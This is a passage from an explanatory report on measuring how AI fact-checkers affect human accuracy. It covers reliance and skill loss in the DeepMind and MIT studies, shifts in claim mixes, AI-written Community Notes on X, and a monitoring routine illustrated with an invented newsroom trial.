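By then, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

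An organisation that didn't measure unaided accuracy again would have missed this harm. Unaided raters scored 67.3% on the same sentences in the second wave, so 70.0% would have looked like a gain of almost 3 points, when it was 4 points lower than unaided raters scored in the later wave.

Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out rather than from practice. Some raters had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. If practice was the main cause, new recruits might still benefit from quoted evidence when experienced colleagues no longer do, so an organisation should measure the two groups separately.

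### Loss of unaided skill in the MIT study

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested the same 67 people in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which searched the web and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, then judged four new ones without help.

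| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before the conversation | +21.3 points |
| New items after the conversation, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items before the conversation, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

These figures are percentage points, although the paper's abstract uses percent signs and MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes people as "21 percent more accurate" with the AI. Someone who starts at 60% accuracy would reach 81% with a gain of 21 percentage points, but only about 73% with a gain of 21 percent.

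MIT News also describes the 15-point decline as a comparison with performance before the study, but both tests came at the end of a session, after people had used the chatbot. The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. On those tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the evidence for a lasting loss is weak.

No group took the same tests without the chatbot, so the decline might have happened anyway. Participants may have become bored with the 40-minute sessions, or the later items may have been harder. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependency or mental fatigue as causes, and acknowledge that a group without AI would help explain the result.

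Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had just become more willing to call everything real, they should have done better on the real items, so they seem to have become worse at telling real from fake. The cause could be tiredness rather than lost skill.

The researchers started with 55 items and removed six that the chatbot had misjudged, so the chatbot was right on all 49 items in the study. The 21-point gain therefore shows only how people respond to a correct AI, and the study provides no estimate of W.

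Participants were very willing to follow the chatbot. When their initial answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they kept it in 99%. Combined with the 21-point gain, these rates imply that accuracy rose from roughly 73% to 94%. If the six removed items were no harder for people than the rest, and the chatbot's wrong answers were as persuasive as its right ones, participants would have ended up right only about 14% of the time on those six. The gain across all 55 items would then have been about 13 points.

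With the errors removed, people also couldn't learn wrong verdicts from the chatbot, so wrong verdicts can't explain the decline in unaided accuracy. But a chatbot that is always right gives people little reason to keep checking, so they could have come to depend on it more than they would on an ordinary chatbot.

People did better on fake items afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). This is weak evidence for designing a chatbot that asks more questions, because the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies without assigning any at random, and about one test in 20 is this significant by chance.

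Users may not notice their skill declining. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants became more convinced that the AI was teaching them to identify false information, while unaided accuracy after the conversations fell across the whole sample. An organisation therefore needs to test its users' unaided accuracy as well as ask them how accurate they think they are.

### Why practice helped in only one study

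The DeepMind raters had much more practice than the MIT participants. Each rater judged about 42 sentences in the first wave alone, while the MIT participants judged 24 new items in a month, half of them with the chatbot's help.

The kind of practice also differed. Unaided DeepMind raters had to find and weigh evidence, which the later test also required. The MIT chatbot did much of this work for people. One participant, noting that the chatbot had checked several sources, said, "I was fairly passive in this process".

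A lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the difference, because the MIT chatbot was always right and participants heard the correct answer to every item they discussed. Twelve correct answers may have been too few to learn from, especially if people remembered the answers without learning how to reach them.

People may also improve more easily at some tasks than at others. Someone who checks sentences with a search engine can learn where to look, which helps with many subjects. The signs that a picture is fake may vary more from one picture to the next.

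The studies don't show that evidence builds skill or that verdicts reduce it, because they differed in all these ways and weaker DeepMind raters may have left. Researchers could randomly assign people to practice for a month with no help, with quoted evidence or with a chatbot's verdicts. They would test everyone without help before and after the month, and again a few weeks later to see whether any loss lasted.

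### When the claims or the model change

Test sets often come from fact-checkers' archives, which contain few true claims. *Fact-check?* cites a count in which 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes' were true or mostly true. The paper also examined 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of Grok's true or false verdicts on posts that users had questioned, 51.4% were "true".

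A change in the mix can lower AI accuracy even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.4, which was right on 88% of a mostly false set of PolitiFact claims, would be right on only 78% if 51.4% of the claims were true and it still recognised the same shares of true and false ones:

0.514 × 65.7% + 0.486 × 90.8% = 78%

The 51.4% figure is uncertain because Grok makes mistakes. But when the researchers used Perplexity's judgements of a sample of 600 requests as the reference, they got 50.2%.

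The languages people use may also differ from those in the test set. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Only 48.9% of the requests were in English, so an English-only trial would leave about half of this use untested.

A new model can change R and W as well as p, because it makes different mistakes and explains its verdicts differently. Testers also need to check that they are testing the version people will use. Grok's public bot, for example, agreed with fact-checkers less often than the versions developers can access directly.

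### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is a good place to study AI fact-checking in public use, because X publishes the notes and their ratings. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI bots to write notes. It shows a note only if raters who have often disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a note-writing bot from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, using Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. The researchers used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people to compare these notes with 1,332 notes people had written on the same set of posts. Only 814 posts had notes of both kinds.

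Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"). Left-leaning raters favored the AI notes by about the same margin, but right-leaning raters favored them by only about 1 point. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

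Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The bot could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings. X's scoring method gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 compared with 0.18), but they weren't significantly more likely to qualify for display. A low display rate can therefore reflect when the notes appeared as well as their quality.

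Ratings also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy. People who criticised a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a person had written it (24.0% and 22.6%). They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), in many cases because the bot had tried to correct a joke or an opinion. A test set of only factual claims would not have revealed this problem.

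The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight accounts that used X's official tool for AI writers. These accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. Among notes with a rating, people found the bots' notes helpful about as often as human ones, but quality varied greatly between bots. Well over three quarters of all notes had no rating yet.

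One bot drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a Boston protest was from 2017, when it was from October 2025. X never displayed the note to the public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post that has since disappeared. Someone who monitored only displayed notes would have missed this error.

The use of bots has also grown. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report by Indicator that, according to its headline, found that eight bots write 50% of the notes on X. This figure isn't directly comparable with CJR's, which covers only the notes the public could see. Even so, an evaluation from 2025 may no longer describe the current system.

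### What field data can show about beliefs

People may use an AI fact-checker too rarely to learn when to trust it. In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question. The true share is probably lower, because the data included only a sample of Grok's replies and may have missed some people's other questions. Some people may also have asked only once because they had no other questions, not because they distrusted the answer.

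In the same data, Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request, while the first helpful Community Note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok first. But the typical Grok reply had only 44 views, so it probably influenced few people besides the person who asked.

The researchers didn't measure whether people trusted Grok's replies or whether the replies were correct. Platform records can show which posts people question, how soon they get an answer and how many others see it. Ratings of notes can show whether people with different politics find them helpful. Neither kind of data shows what readers believed before and after seeing a verdict, which researchers need to know to estimate its effect.

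How often people share a post is an imperfect measure of whether they believe it. CJR cites research showing that posts get fewer reposts and likes after a Community Note appears. Some people may have stopped believing the post, while others may still believe it but not want to share something with a correction attached.

Displayed notes are also a poor source of reference verdicts for testing an AI. *Fact-check?* explains that X doesn't show ordinary readers the notes that confirm a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in that study. An organisation that tested the AI only against displayed notes would learn very little about whether it recognises true claims.

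A platform could ask a random sample of people who request a fact-check how likely they think the claim is to be true. Half would answer before seeing the AI's reply and half afterwards. If fact-checkers then established which claims were true, the platform could compare the two groups' accuracy to see how much the replies improved or harmed people's judgement. The question would need to be brief, and the platform shouldn't delay replies about urgent dangers.

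### A monitoring routine

An organisation whose staff use the AI regularly can measure R and W by placing claims with known answers among the real ones. Fact-checkers should agree on the answers in advance and include claims that the current version of the AI gets wrong. Staff should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. The organisation should replace the test claims often, because people may remember them and the AI may find the answers online.

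Because the test claims include extra AI errors, fact-checkers should also check a random sample of the real claims each month, including those the AI settled without human review. The sample gives an up-to-date p and shows whether the topics, languages or shares of true and false claims have changed.

People should judge some of the test claims, perhaps one in ten, without the AI. These tests keep the baseline current and show whether people are losing skill. They should be given before and after people use the AI, since the decline in the MIT study was larger when measured afterwards. If unaided accuracy falls, the organisation can have a randomly chosen group work without the AI for a few weeks to see whether their skill recovers.

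The monthly report should show separately how often people reject correct verdicts (1 − R) and, for true-or-false claims, how often they follow wrong ones (1 − W). It should also show the number of judgements behind each rate. If W is about 50% and the organisation collects 100 judgements of AI errors a month, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 7 points. Only a change of about 14 points or more would be distinguishable from chance, so smaller teams should combine several months when looking for gradual changes.

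Every new model, and every major change to the search tool or the display, needs a new trial with people. Before switching everyone to the new version, the organisation should randomly assign some staff to it and the rest to the old one. If it only compared one month with the next, it couldn't separate the effect of the new version from changes in the news or in people's skill.

A supplier may also update a model without telling its customers. The organisation can run the same set of claims through the AI every day and look for sudden changes in its verdicts or explanations. This takes few resources because it doesn't involve users, but it shows only that the AI has changed. The organisation still needs a trial to find out how the change affects people.

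### A worked month

In an invented example, a newsroom gives half its staff a new version of its AI fact-checker for a month, while the other half keep the old one. The new version is more accurate, but it gives shorter answers with fewer quoted passages.

| Invented results | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 6% | 7% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 50% | 80% |
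| Unaided accuracy on the AI's errors | 52% | 48% |
| AI-assisted accuracy | 87.4% | 85.7% |

AI accuracy rises by 5 points, but AI-assisted accuracy falls by 1.7. For the new version, the calculation is

0.90 × 93% + 0.10 × 20% = 85.7%

Out of every 1,000 claims, the new version of the AI gets 100 wrong, compared with 150 for the old version. But staff follow 80 of the new version's wrong verdicts, up from 75, and reject 63 of its correct ones, up from 51.

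The newsroom might miss the problem if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose that, for each version, it estimated AI accuracy from 500 real claims and collected 400 judgements of correct verdicts and 200 of wrong ones. The 1.7-point fall in overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall in W from 50% to 20% is far too large to be due to chance.

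The new version's errors are slightly harder to spot, since unaided accuracy on them is 48%, down from 52%. That 4-point drop explains little of the 30-point fall in W. The new version also fails the earlier rule that W may be at most 5 points below unaided accuracy on the same claims, because the gap is 28 points.

The newsroom therefore keeps the old version and runs another trial of the new one with the quoted passages restored. If people respond to it as they did to the old version, AI-assisted accuracy should rise to

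0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 50% = 89.6%
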